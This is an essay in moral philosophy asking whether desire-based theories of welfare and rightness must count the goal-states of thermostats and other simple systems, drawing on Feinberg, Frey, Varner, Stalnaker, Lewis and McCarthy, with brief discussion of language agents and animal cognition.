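# Should only the desires of sentient beings count morally?

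## Desire-based theories and the thermostat problem

In ethics, a desire-based theory is one on which what is good for someone, or what is right, depends on whether desires are satisfied. Many philosophers and economists have held such theories since the middle of the twentieth century. Most of the debate has been about which human desires should count, but proponents must also specify whose desires count. On the most common definition, a desire is a disposition to bring something about, and a great many things have such dispositions.

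Suppose a thermostat is set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, the room is at 68, and the heating comes on. Alonzo Fyfe, who writes a blog on ethics and has built a moral theory on desires, asked in 2009 whether it is reasonable to explain this by saying that the thermostat desires a room at 72 degrees and believes the room is at 68, and that this desire and belief together lead it to heat the room intentionally. Most people will want to answer no. Fyfe argued that this answer requires a definition of desire that excludes the thermostat and a reason for defining desire that way. He wanted the same definition to settle whether worms, oysters, lobsters, frogs, cattle, and machines in general have desires.

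He admitted that he had no such definition. He had adopted the account of desire most popular among philosophers of mind, while granting that popularity is poor evidence of truth. He thought the greatest objection to his own theory was that there may be no desires at all. So many questions about what desires are and who has them remain open that a mature theory of action might drop the notion, and his moral theory would then have to be dropped too. He could reply that talk of beliefs and desires is very useful for predicting what other people will do, and that nobody has a rival theory that predicts it better. This is a fair reply to the worry that desires don't exist, but it doesn't solve the thermostat problem, because the same talk predicts a thermostat's behaviour perfectly well.

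One of Fyfe's readers suggested that a thermostat has at most a desire derived from whoever turned the dial. But this makes the status of a goal depend on where the goal came from. A thermostat that came together by accident, with the same parts and target, would then have a desire that the factory model lacks.

### Three theories that count desires

Preference utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest satisfaction of preferences, whereas older utilitarians added up pleasure or happiness. This fits a principle from the economist John Harsanyi, quoted in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Among philosophers, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer were early advocates of preference-based accounts of a person's good. The instruction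 to satisfy preferences does not by itself limit the sum to human preferences or to felt ones.

The desire-fulfilment theory of welfare concerns only what makes a life go well for the one who lives it, and leaves open what anyone ought to do about that. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, defends a version with no restrictions on which desires count. Every satisfied desire is good for its holder in proportion to the desire's strength, every frustrated desire is bad in the same proportion, and the value of a life is the total. If $s_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th desire, and $e_i$ is $+1$ when the desired thing is the case and $-1$ when it is not, the welfare in the life is $\sum_i s_i e_i$.

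That sum includes no term for feelings. Lukas wants people in the 29th century to flourish, and if they will, his desire counts as satisfied now, though he doesn't know whether it is. Defenders of the theory see this as an attraction because it lets them explain what is wrong with the life of Thomas Nagel's deceived businessman, who is happy because he falsely believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. He wants love and respect, and he has neither. Hedonism, the view that welfare consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, cannot easily explain this. But if getting what one wants can be good for a person who never experiences getting it, then the thermostat's lack of experience is not, by itself, a reason to deny that a room at 72 degrees is good for the thermostat.

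Fyfe's theory, desire utilitarianism, evaluates desires before it evaluates acts. *Definition* (Fyfe, 2016) defines a good desire as one that tends to fulfil other desires. To fulfil a desire that P is to create a state of affairs in which P is true. The theory began as a repair to rule utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if it follows the best rules but has trouble with cases where breaking a good rule would do more good. *Desirism* (Fyfe, 2009) replaces the rules with desires, which Fyfe describes as rules wired into the brain. People always act on the most and strongest of their desires, given their beliefs, so nobody can break such a rule. They can only change the desire, and must then take into account what the changed desire will lead to on every other occasion. Fyfe came to accept the name "desirism" partly because he thinks value is a relation between states of affairs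 and desires, not a quantity called utility to be maximised. The new name also helped with a stock objection, that torturing a child would be right if enough people enjoyed it. Fyfe asks instead whether people have reason to encourage a desire to torture children, and they plainly do not.

Fyfe (2012), *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, lists praise, condemnation, reward and punishment as the means of encouraging desires, and these work on malleable desires. A participant in *While We're on the Subject of Metaethics*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, complained that Fyfe gives no calculus for weighing desires. Fyfe answered a similar worry by saying that a rough estimate will do, much as one can estimate the money in a few dozen bank accounts from the largest balances. That works if one knows which desires to include. If thermostats have desires, a householder's wish to save fuel tends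 to thwart them, which counts against the wish.

### The argument from simple systems

Several terms need fixing before the problem can take a definite shape. A *functional desire* is a disposition to act in ways that tend, given one's beliefs, to bring about some state of affairs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the best-known formulation in 1984, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that even an opponent of this approach calls it the "standard theory" of desire. The clause about beliefs does real work. If a lamp stands next to the thermostat's sensor, the sensor reads 75 and the heating stays off while the room goes cold. The thermostat still acts in a way that would keep the room at 72 if its reading were accurate, just as a thirsty person may drink from a polluted river. (Whether a reading deserves the name "belief" is another matter.)

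*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. Some authors call this "sentience", but the narrower sense used in Mogensen (2024), *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, is more useful here. In that sense, *sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient. A *welfare subject* is a being whose life can go better or worse for it. An individual has *moral standing* if it matters morally in its own right and for its own sake, as people do.

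Singer held that a being has moral standing if and only if it is a welfare subject, and that it is a welfare subject if and only if it is sentient. As Mogensen observes, the second claim is hard to reconcile with the desire-fulfilment theory, which Singer also held at the time (he has since become a hedonist). It is far from obvious that a being must be conscious to have fulfilled desires.

The problem can now take the form of an argument:

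1. The satisfaction of a desire counts, either as a good for whoever has the desire or directly in deciding what is right.
2. To have a desire is to be in a certain functional state, namely to have a disposition of the kind just defined.
3. Thermostats and other simple systems have such dispositions.
4. So the satisfaction of their desires counts.

A theory is desire-based because it claims that satisfying desires counts, though nearly every defender would qualify that claim. The functional definition of desire also has good support. Most of a person's desires are unconscious most of the time. Mogensen, for example, wants a holiday in the Seychelles and has presumably wanted it all along, though he seldom thinks about it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people could plausibly know that an advanced alien species had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether it had any experiences.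 The alien case is also a reason not to define desire as a brain state, because that definition would exclude not only the thermostat but also aliens with some other sort of organ.

The premise about thermostats is weaker. One can object that a few parts wired to a switch do not act on a belief. Some philosophers hold that having beliefs and desires is being interpretable as having them, and they face the same difficulty with thermometers. Daniel Dennett responds that the interpretation must explain the thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact would. A thermostat fails this test because a wiring diagram explains it completely.

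Someone who rejects the premise about thermostats still faces the same argument about more complicated systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply it to language agents, programs that surround a language model with written records of observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and worked their suggestions into the plan. This disposition is much richer than a thermostat's, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent has desires and may well have wellbeing, whether or not it is conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several other philosophers who think that AI systems could matter morally without consciousness. Companies raise the same issue. As Mogensen remarks, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," even though people speak literally of what a company wants.

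### Where a filter can go

Anyone who accepts a desire-based theory but rejects its conclusion about thermostats has to add a restriction, and one option is to narrow the definition of desire. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed for whatever reason to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction (attitudinal desire) matters, the thermostat has no desire of the relevant sort. The hedonic theory of desire, on which to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, is stricter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person might act from a Kantian desire to do their duty and take no pleasure in it.

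A theory can also filter desires by who holds them. On this approach, the thermostat may have a genuine desire, but the desire doesn't count because the thermostat is the wrong kind of thing. Two such filters are the belief requirement (only the desires of beings with beliefs count) and the sentience requirement (only the desires of sentient beings count). Unlike a definition of desire, these filters need a moral reason for the exclusion. *Desire Utilitarianism (2002)*, an unsigned forum statement of the theory, flatly denies that there is one. It argues that including some desires and excluding others would require some to have an intrinsic "ought-to-be-includedness", and that no such property exists. That argument is strongest when the excluded party is a person, since ignoring a person's desires means treating the person as a mere tool. A thermostat presumably is a mere tool, but giving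 that as the reason to ignore its desires assumes that they don't count, which is what the filter was supposed to establish.

The remaining option is to restrict which satisfactions count. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the view that a desired thing benefits someone only when they desire it and are aware of it at the same time. The view is motivated by Derek Parfit's example of the stranger. You meet someone with what people believe to be a fatal disease, you strongly want them to be cured, you never meet again, and later, unknown to you, they recover. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes your life go better, and an awareness condition avoids that conclusion. Whether it also excludes the thermostat depends on what awareness is, since a thermostat does register that the room has reached 72 degrees. If registering is enough, the thermostat meets the condition,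 and if awareness has to be conscious, the condition is just a consciousness requirement.

### The restrictions that desire theories already carry

Hardly anyone defends a desire-based theory without restrictions, so it is worth checking whether the usual restrictions already exclude the thermostat.

The least controversial restriction admits only intrinsic desires, which are desires for a thing for its own sake. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player only to hear a band. The listener benefits from hearing the band, not from turning on the player. The thermostat passes this test because, unlike its owner, who wants the room warm for comfort, it has no further end that the warmth would serve.

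Other theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have after fully grasping the facts. Someone who craves cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe cherry allergy, would presumably lose the craving on learning of it. A well-known problem with this restriction is that the fully informed version of a person may want caviar that the actual person would hate. Heathwood thinks the restriction is unnecessary, because eating the pie is good in itself for the person who craves it but bad once the resulting illness is counted. Whether or not the restriction is needed, it does not exclude the thermostat. It is hard to say what informing a thermostat would amount to, but a more accurate sensor would not change its target.

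Restricting the theory to self-regarding desires looks more promising, but it excludes the thermostat without excluding similar devices. Mark Overvold proposed that a desire bears on someone's welfare only if its object is a state of affairs that cannot obtain at a time when that person does not exist. This excludes your desire that Parfit's stranger recover, since the stranger can recover whether or not you are still alive. It also excludes the thermostat, since a room can be at 72 degrees with no thermostat in it. But a computer chip that slows itself down to keep its own temperature under a limit has a target that cannot obtain unless the chip exists, and it is hard to believe that this difference makes the chip matter when the thermostat does not. As Heathwood points out, the restriction also excludes desires that seem to matter a good deal, such as a fan's desire that the team win.

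Another proposal is to count only the desires that a person wants to have. Some philosophers have offered it in reply to Parfit's example of an addict who wakes each morning with an intense desire for a drug and always has a supply at hand. If we simply added up satisfied desires, this would be a good life. The proposal would exclude both the thermostat and the chip, because simple systems have no desires about their desires. But many animals, some people with mental disabilities, and people who live in the moment and never consider what they want also lack such desires.

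The familiar restrictions either fail to exclude simple systems or exclude them with unacceptable consequences, so a desire theorist who wants to exclude them will need a restriction designed for that purpose. Mogensen grants that adding a requirement of sentience or consciousness looks ad hoc, but replies that it is not obviously more ad hoc than the restrictions already adopted in response to other counterexamples. The comparison is fair up to a point, but most of those restrictions exclude only some of a person's desires, whereas a requirement on the holder excludes every desire of a being that fails to meet it. The rule that a desire counts only if its holder wants to have it does the same to many animals, and Heathwood treats this as an objection to the rule.

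## Counting only the desires of beings that have beliefs

The belief requirement looks less arbitrary than the usual restrictions because wanting something already seems to involve taking the world to be a certain way. Someone who wants a beer walks to the fridge because they think there is beer in it. If they thought the beer was in the cellar, the same desire would lead them there. Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) describes everyday psychology as a theory about beliefs and desires, two very different sorts of functional state. A dog deprived of food acquires a desire for food, which generally grows stronger the longer it goes without. If the dog also believes there is a meaty bone in a certain place, the belief and the desire together produce a new desire to go there.

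Without any beliefs, the dog's hunger would not lead it to do one thing rather than another. The definition of a functional desire seems to require beliefs, since it includes the clause "given one's beliefs". A defender of the belief requirement can therefore claim to be applying the definition strictly rather than adding a condition. On this reading, the thermostat has no desires because it has no beliefs, so the defender has the advantage of not needing a separate moral reason to exclude it. How much this achieves depends on what a belief is and whether anyone can explain belief without mentioning desire.

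### Feinberg on interests and cognitive equipment

The best-known argument of this kind is in Feinberg's (1974) *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, which argues that the beings that can have rights are those that have, or can have, interests. Feinberg called this the interest principle and gave two reasons for it. Someone must be able to represent a right-holder, and representing a being means representing its interests. A right-holder must also be capable of benefiting, and a being without interests has no "sake" for anyone to act for. The principle bears on welfare as well as rights, because Feinberg thought that a creature without interests has no good of its own.

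Feinberg's example of a thing without interests is the Taj Mahal. People may have a duty to maintain it, but they can hardly have a duty to help or relieve it. Feinberg suspected that this is because mere things have no "conative life", by which he meant any sort of wanting or striving. This includes conscious wishes and hopes, unconscious drives and goals, and even latent tendencies and directions of growth. Interests must somehow be made out of these, so the Taj Mahal has none. But many of the higher animals have appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, and Feinberg argued that a trustee who looks after money left to a dog is serving the dog's interests, not just guarding an object.

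On its own, that list would admit plants, because trees have directions of growth, and Aristotle and Aquinas both credited them with natural ends. So Feinberg added the condition that an interest "presupposes at least rudimentary cognitive equipment", because interests consist of desires and aims, which presuppose something like belief. A creature may want X because it seeks anything with a certain feature and X appears to have that feature. Or it may want X because it believes, or at least has a "brute expectation", that X will lead to something else it wants.

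That leaves the creature's desire for Y itself. Feinberg imagined a creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue Y, with no idea why, and he thought that such a propensity would not qualify as a desire. This step matters for the thermostat, which is likewise built to pursue whatever temperature the dial shows. It is also the weakest step in the argument, because people's intrinsic desires look much the same. Hardly anyone wants to be free of pain because they believe that being free of pain has some further attractive feature. If every desire had to rest on a belief about its object, intrinsic desires would not qualify, yet most desire theorists think those are the desires that count.

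Feinberg's actual conclusion is weaker and easier to defend. He said that we never have grounds for attributing a desire to a creature we know to be incapable of even rudimentary beliefs. On this reading, the requirement applies to the creature, not to each of its desires. An unreasoned drive can be a desire as long as the creature also has beliefs that guide how it pursues the drive's object.

Feinberg also had to explain why people say that plants have needs. He distinguished two senses of the word. "A needs X" may mean only that X is necessary for one of A's goals or functions. A car needs petrol in this sense, but it isn't harmed by going without. "A needs X" may also mean that A will be worse off without X, and only a being with interests can have needs of this kind. He treated talk of plants flourishing in a similar way. Gardeners pinch the dead flowers off a bush before it can form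 seeds, so that it will keep producing new ones. People say that the bush is flourishing, although the gardener has thwarted its natural tendency to make seeds. Feinberg held that the human interest in the bush is what flourishes. This explanation works well for garden shrubs but less well for weeds, as he conceded in a footnote, where he attributed talk of flourishing weeds to irony or an animistic metaphor.

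The same principle excludes species, because a species has no beliefs or wants, although its members may. On his account, companies and states have interests, but these reduce to the interests of the people who belong to them.

Feinberg said that trees, having no conscious wants or goals, cannot know satisfaction or frustration, pleasure or pain, but he didn't think an interest has to be felt to be set back. If someone libels him in a remote part of the country and he never learns of it, he has still been injured, because he has an interest in his reputation as well as in avoiding hurt feelings. He even thought that some interests can survive a person's death. So belief is not just a stand-in for feeling here. Cognition determines who has interests, but those interests can be satisfied or thwarted without the being's knowledge. This suits a desire theorist who wants to exclude the thermostat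 and still say that the deceived businessman is badly off.

### Frey's argument that animals have no interests

Feinberg asked for rudimentary beliefs and assumed that dogs and cats have them. R. G. Frey, a preference utilitarian who had studied under Hare, argued that they don't. The argument in his *Interests and Rights* (1980) runs roughly as follows:

1. A being has interests, in the sense that matters morally, only if it has desires.
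2. A being has a desire only if it has a corresponding belief.
3. To believe something is to hold that a sentence is true.
4. Only a being with language can hold that a sentence is true.
5. Animals lack language.
6. So animals have no beliefs, no desires and no interests.

Frey argued that interests must depend on desires rather than needs, because a tractor needs oil just as a dog needs water, yet tractors have no interests. He illustrated the link between desires and beliefs with a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. Frey took this to be the belief that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. Likewise, he thought that a cat that believes the door is locked would have to believe that the sentence "The door is locked" is true. He saw no reason to credit a cat or a human infant with such a belief.

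In the passage that *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) reproduces from his book, Frey says that animals can suffer and are therefore conscious, but that they lack the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences and acts as their own. A cow in pain suffers, but if it has no desires, it does not want the pain to stop. Its pain would have to matter for some reason other than the frustration of a desire, and a theory that counts only desires allows no such reason.

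An obvious objection is that not every desire needs a belief. Frey's example of the Gutenberg Bible suits his argument because nobody could want one without knowing a good deal about books. But a thirsty dog may simply want water, without first believing that it lacks water. Frey anticipated this objection and asked whether the dog is aware of its simple desire. If it is, it must be able to recognise the desire as its own, which takes the reflective awareness that he thought animals lack. If it isn't, then all of the dog's desires are unconscious, and he doubted that a creature could have only unconscious desires.

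This confuses two kinds of awareness. A dog can be aware of the water, and find its thirst unpleasant, without thinking of itself as having a desire. People are often in the same state when they reach for a glass in the middle of a conversation. The reply from simple desires therefore still holds. But defending animals this way means giving up the belief requirement, at least for desires like thirst, so a defender of that requirement cannot use the reply.

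The claim that beliefs are attitudes to sentences is weaker still. An English speaker and a Portuguese speaker can both believe that the door is locked, although they would hold different sentences to be true. The claim may also lead to a regress. If believing that the door is locked consists in believing that a certain sentence is true, then that belief must consist in believing that a further sentence is true, and so on. Frey could stop the regress by saying that holding a sentence true is not itself a belief, but then he would have to explain what it is and why a creature without language could not do something similar with a perception or an image.

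Tom Regan, who defended animal rights against Frey in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), argued that children could never learn language if they needed it to have beliefs. Suppose that a parent holds up a ball and says "ball". To learn the word, the child must take the parent to be talking about the ball, which is already a belief or something very like one. This is a good argument against the claim that all belief requires language, and it means that Frey cannot rule out a cat's beliefs merely by observing that it doesn't talk. It does not show that cats have beliefs, though, because infants might have a special capacity for acquiring language that cats lack.

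Frey had another argument for the same conclusion. A believer, he thought, must grasp the difference between true and false beliefs, which requires the concept of belief, and that concept requires language. Donald Davidson gave a similar argument. But young children seem to have beliefs before they have the concept of belief. Two- and three-year-olds say they think the ball is under the bed, and their parents take them at their word. Most developmental psychologists hold that children do not acquire a robust concept of belief until about the age of four, some two years after they begin to talk quite well. A follower of Davidson could insist that three-year-olds therefore have no beliefs, but this would no longer be a theory of what anyone means by "belief".

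In *Animal Minds*, Hans-Johann Glock calls the general position "lingualism" and defines it as the view, held on conceptual grounds, that beliefs, desires and intentions require a public language such as English, as opposed to an inner system of symbols. The restriction to public languages is important because, if Jerry Fodor was right that thought takes place in an inner language, an animal could have that language and be unable to speak.

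A better argument for the lingualist is that if nobody can say exactly what an animal believes, perhaps it believes nothing. We might say that a cat believes there is cheese in the kitchen, but a kitchen is a room for preparing food in an artificial dwelling, and the cat knows nothing about preparing food or building dwellings. Yet it doesn't follow that the cat has no beliefs. The difficulty may come from having to describe its belief in human words, and many human beliefs have no precise content either.

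Experiments show what sort of state is needed to explain an animal's behaviour, even if no English sentence captures that state. Richard Morris (1984) trained rats to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water. After a few days, they could swim almost directly to it from a starting point they had never used, which a fixed sequence of turns would not explain. The usual explanation is that the rats had a cognitive map, a representation of where things are, which they could combine with the goal of reaching the platform. A map is not a sentence, but it guides action as a belief is supposed to. Frey's argument fails if such states are beliefs. If he reserved the word "belief" for a more sophisticated state, he would need to explain why having a desire should depend on that state.

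### Varner's tests for desire

Gary Varner's *In Nature's Interests?* (1998) offered a less demanding version of the requirement, which biologists could apply. He held that an animal desires something if it is disposed to pursue that thing, pursues it in the way it does because of practical reasoning, and is at least potentially conscious of that reasoning. Practical reasoning combines a goal with something like a belief about how to reach it, so the animal needs beliefs, but not sentences or the concept of a belief.

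His behavioural evidence came from experiments on learning, including serial reversal. An animal learns that food is in the yellow tube. The experimenter then moves the food to the blue tube, waits for the animal to learn this, moves it back, and keeps repeating the process. If the animal is only strengthening and weakening habits, it should take about as long to adjust to each switch as to the last. If it has worked out that the food moves, it should adjust faster each time. In the 1960s, M. E. Bitterman had compared species on such problems and found that rats, monkeys and pigeons improved over repeated reversals, but fish did not. Turtles improved when choosing between places but not when choosing between visual cues.

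The neurological evidence concerned the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where damage impairs planning in people. Mammals have this region, and birds seem to have something with a similar function. Varner concluded that mammals and birds have desires and fish do not, with reptiles in between. But he thought fish probably feel pain, so his test for desire excludes some animals that a test for sentience would include.

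Later work supports him on birds. *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility* (Dieter Lukas, 2024) analysed serial reversal experiments on wild-caught grackles, a kind of American blackbird, and found that the birds became better at switching. The comparison of brains has also held up, though more loosely. Birds have no layered prefrontal cortex, but a region towards the back of the forebrain appears to do many of the same things. This helps the case for birds and weakens the case against fish, because lacking the mammalian structure doesn't show that an animal lacks the capacity.

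The evidence on reptiles and amphibians is mixed. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, as summarised in emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, thinks that a lizard whose situation changes freezes and then responds, in a chain of go or no-go decisions, while mammals arguably consider more than one option at a time. That would put the line about where Varner drew it. But Yuxiang Liu and colleagues reported in 2016 that a poison frog improves over serial reversals, the sort of behaviour that was supposed to distinguish mammals and birds.

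Other experiments test something close to Feinberg's "brute expectation". Experimenters let an animal get used to a good reward, then replace it with a poorer one and see whether the animal's behaviour deteriorates as if it had expected better. Mammals show this effect. Goldfish, toads and turtles have not shown it, and the results for pigeons and starlings conflict. These results fit Varner's view of mammals and fish, but fit his view of birds less well. However, researchers have argued that fish, snakes, lizards and turtles navigate by cognitive maps, in which case they have the same sort of representation as Morris's rats.

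These tests don't all draw the line in the same place, which is unsurprising because biologists long ago abandoned the idea that living species form a ladder from lower to higher. A goldfish's failure on one task is also poor evidence about fish in general. Varner's method seems a sound way to collect evidence about flexible, goal-directed learning, but his exclusion of fish looks much less secure than his inclusion of mammals.

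### How much belief to require

A more serious problem for the belief requirement is that a simple mechanism can produce the behaviour in Varner's tests. The two main quantities in Lukas's model of the grackles are how quickly a bird updates its association between a tube and food, and how strongly that association influences its next choice. Over the reversals, the rate of updating rose and the influence of the learned association fell. The model doesn't rule out other processes in the birds. But a short program that adjusted those two quantities for itself would also improve at reversals, and most people would be no more concerned about its desires than about the thermostat's.

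Varner can reply that his definition also requires the reasoning to be potentially conscious. He later argued that certain kinds of learning are evidence of consciousness because they involve forming and testing hypotheses, which people report doing consciously. Such reports may be unreliable, since people are prone to invent explanations of how they solved a problem. Even if the reports are accurate, this reply excludes the program because it lacks consciousness, not because it lacks beliefs, since it tracks its situation and revises its expectations as well as the bird does.

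So the belief requirement faces a dilemma. If having a belief requires language or the concept of belief, then the thermostat has no beliefs, but neither do infants or animals, and denying that a baby's hunger counts is worse than accepting that a thermostat's target does. If a belief is only an internal state that varies with the world and guides behaviour towards a goal, then infants and animals have beliefs, but so does the thermostat, whose sensor reading varies with the room's temperature and controls the heating. The reply from simple desires also fails to exclude the thermostat, because hunger and thirst are responses to departures from a state that the body maintains, and a thermostat likewise corrects departures from a set state.

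The natural response is to look for an intermediate view. One could say that a state is a belief only if the system can use it for several different goals and revise it in the light of further information. A rat could use its map of the pool to reach the platform, to avoid a place where something frightened it, or to go somewhere new if the food moved, whereas the thermostat's reading only turns the heating on or off. This view would admit rats, most other vertebrates and presumably infants, though it is hard to be confident about newborns. It would exclude the thermostat, and the exclusion would not be ad hoc, because flexible use is a large part of what makes it helpful to talk about beliefs.

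But the requirement would not exclude much beyond the thermostat. A robot vacuum cleaner builds a map of a flat, corrects it when someone moves the sofa, and uses it to clean the floor and to find its charging station from any room. It passes any version of this test that a rat in a pool passes, unless the test also requires experience. Perhaps the vacuum cleaner does have desires in a modest sense, but it is hard to see why adding a map to a machine should make the satisfaction of its goals matter. Belief may well be required for desire, as Feinberg thought, without being what makes a desire count.

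## Defining belief and desire without going in a circle

The standard definitions of belief and desire also pose a problem for the belief requirement. In a passage from *Inquiry* (1984) that Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Robert Stalnaker defines the two in terms of each other. He uses the functional definition of desire, on which someone who desires that P is disposed to do what would tend to make P true if their beliefs were correct. Someone who believes that P is disposed to do what would tend to get them what they want if P were true and their other beliefs were correct. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain takes an umbrella, which would keep them dry if it did rain.

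Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief and belief in terms of desire. This is awkward for the rule that only the desires of believers count. To apply that rule, we need to tell whether a thing has beliefs before we decide what it desires, and his definitions give us no way to do that.

Under Stalnaker's definition, the belief requirement excludes nothing, because crediting something with a desire automatically credits it with a belief. Suppose someone claims that a stone on a hillside desires to be lower down, since it is disposed to roll. The requirement should rule this out, because stones have no beliefs. But if the stone has this desire, then by Stalnaker's definition it also believes that nothing is in its way, because rolling would get it lower down if nothing were. If a tree stops it, we can say that its belief was false. One could object that stones do not act, but then the notion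 of action excludes the stone and the belief requirement adds nothing.

Stalnaker improved the account by requiring that a belief also *indicate* something, which means that under optimal conditions the believer would be in that state only if P, and because of P or something that entails it. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, explains why indication isn't enough by itself. The temperature of a pavement indicates the temperature of the air above it, and Stalnaker pointed out that a shiny enough bald head indicates something about its surroundings. Neither is a belief, because neither the pavement nor the owner of the head is disposed to act accordingly. The stone has the disposition but doesn't meet the indication condition, since nothing in it varies with whether there is a tree in the way. Indication is therefore a partly independent test, and the thermostat passes it,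 because its sensor varies with the temperature of the room and controls the heating.

Beliefs can also be told from desires by their direction of fit. If a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, but if a desire doesn't match the world, the world should change. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, observe that philosophers usually take the claim about desire to mean that a mismatch should motivate the subject to act. They call the view that desires are essentially motivations the main dogma about desire, and note that few people defend it in detail. If direction of fit is understood in this motivational way, the thermostat has states of both kinds. When the sensor reading doesn't match the room, the reading changes, and when the dial setting doesn't match the room, the heating changes the room.

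### Lewis's method of joint definition

Terms that depend on each other can still be well defined. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), David Lewis showed how to define a group of terms together, and two years later he applied the method to the mind. He compared it to a detective telling the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and what each did. The guests may not know who X is, but they know what someone must have done to be X, including with Y and Z. If exactly one trio fits the story, those three are the culprits.

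The method works as follows for a very small theory of belief and desire:

1. Write the theory as a single sentence: "A cold room causes the belief that the room is cold, and this belief and the desire for a warm room together cause the heating to come on."
2. Replace the mental terms with variables: "A cold room causes $x$, and $x$ and $y$ together cause the heating to come on." Call this $T(x, y)$.
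3. Say that some pair of states fits: $\exists x\,\exists y\,T(x, y)$. This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It mentions rooms, heating and causes, but not beliefs or desires.
4. Define each term by its place in the sentence. The belief that the room is cold is the state that fills the place of $x$ in the pair that fits, and the desire for a warm room is the state that fills the place of $y$.

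This removes the vicious circle, because someone who had never heard of belief or desire could understand the definitions. The two still depend on each other, but only in the way the detective's suspects do.

Unfortunately, a thermostat fits this theory. The switch that closes when the sensor cools takes the place of $x$, and the dial setting takes the place of $y$. Lewis had in mind a much larger theory, containing everything that common sense takes for granted about how mental states relate to perception, behaviour and one another, and no thermostat comes close to fitting it. But common sense mostly concerns adult humans. If the theory includes the platitude that people can usually say what they believe, infants and fish do not fit it either. Lewis allowed a state to qualify if most of the platitudes held. That standard might include infants, but a still laxer one would include the thermostat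 too. The method gives no guidance on how much of the theory a system must fit.

Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief makes the choice even clearer. In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), he writes that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of that belief, and he doubts that there is a sharp line between beliefs and desires. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. This belief involves an indefinitely long list of dispositions, such as being ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Some of them are dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprised to find the fridge empty. If a robot had every disposition on the list except those to feel something, a filter that excluded it for that reason would really be a requirement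 of consciousness. If we leave the feelings out, systems match the list to different degrees, and a yes-or-no filter needs a cut-off.

### Two readings of one thermostat

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a man called Jay who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. From this we can predict that he will stay away. But if we know only that he stayed away, he might equally have wanted to see her and believed that she wouldn't be there. One act is compatible with many combinations of belief and desire. To find out which combination Jay has, we can ask him, or see what he does when Sally walks into a café.

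A thermostat's behaviour gives us much less evidence of what it believes and wants. Suppose the room is at 68 degrees and the heating is on. We could say that the thermostat believes the room is at 68 and wants it at 72, or that it believes the room is at 72 and wants it at 76. On either reading, it heats when it believes the room is colder than it wants. If $T$ is the actual temperature, the first reading predicts heating when $T < 72$. The second, on which the thermostat's belief is always 4 degrees too high, predicts heating when $T + 4 < 76$. These conditions are equivalent, so both readings predict the same behaviour at every temperature. The same is true if we add any other number to both the belief and the desire.

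This matters a good deal if satisfying desires is what counts. When the room reaches 72, the heating goes off. On the ordinary reading, the thermostat now has what it wants. On the other reading, it wrongly believes that the room has reached 76, so its desire is frustrated and will stay frustrated as long as the device works normally. If we add up satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, the choice of reading determines whether the same warm room raises or lowers the total, and we can't tell from the thermostat's behavior which reading is right.

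Stalnaker's indication condition seems to support the ordinary reading, because under good conditions the sensor is in its present state only when the room is at 68. But good conditions for a thermostat are presumably the ones its manufacturer intended, so the condition relies on the designer's purpose.

A system that did more would give us better evidence. Suppose it uses the same temperature reading to decide when to drain the pipes before they freeze. If it believed the room was four degrees warmer than it is, it would drain them too late. If it drains them in time, a defender of the odd interpretation has to add that it also wrongly believes water freezes at 36 degrees. If it then advises people on whether to wear a coat, the odd interpretation needs another mistake to cancel out the first. A determined interpreter could keep adding such mistakes, but the ordinary interpretation would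 soon explain the behaviour far better.

### McCarthy, Searle and Dennett

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy credited a simple thermostat with three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict what the machine will do or repair it.

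He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat in order to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke. But he found it useful to do so when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the problem turned out to be a stuck valve, but talking about beliefs was a convenient way to list sensible things to check.

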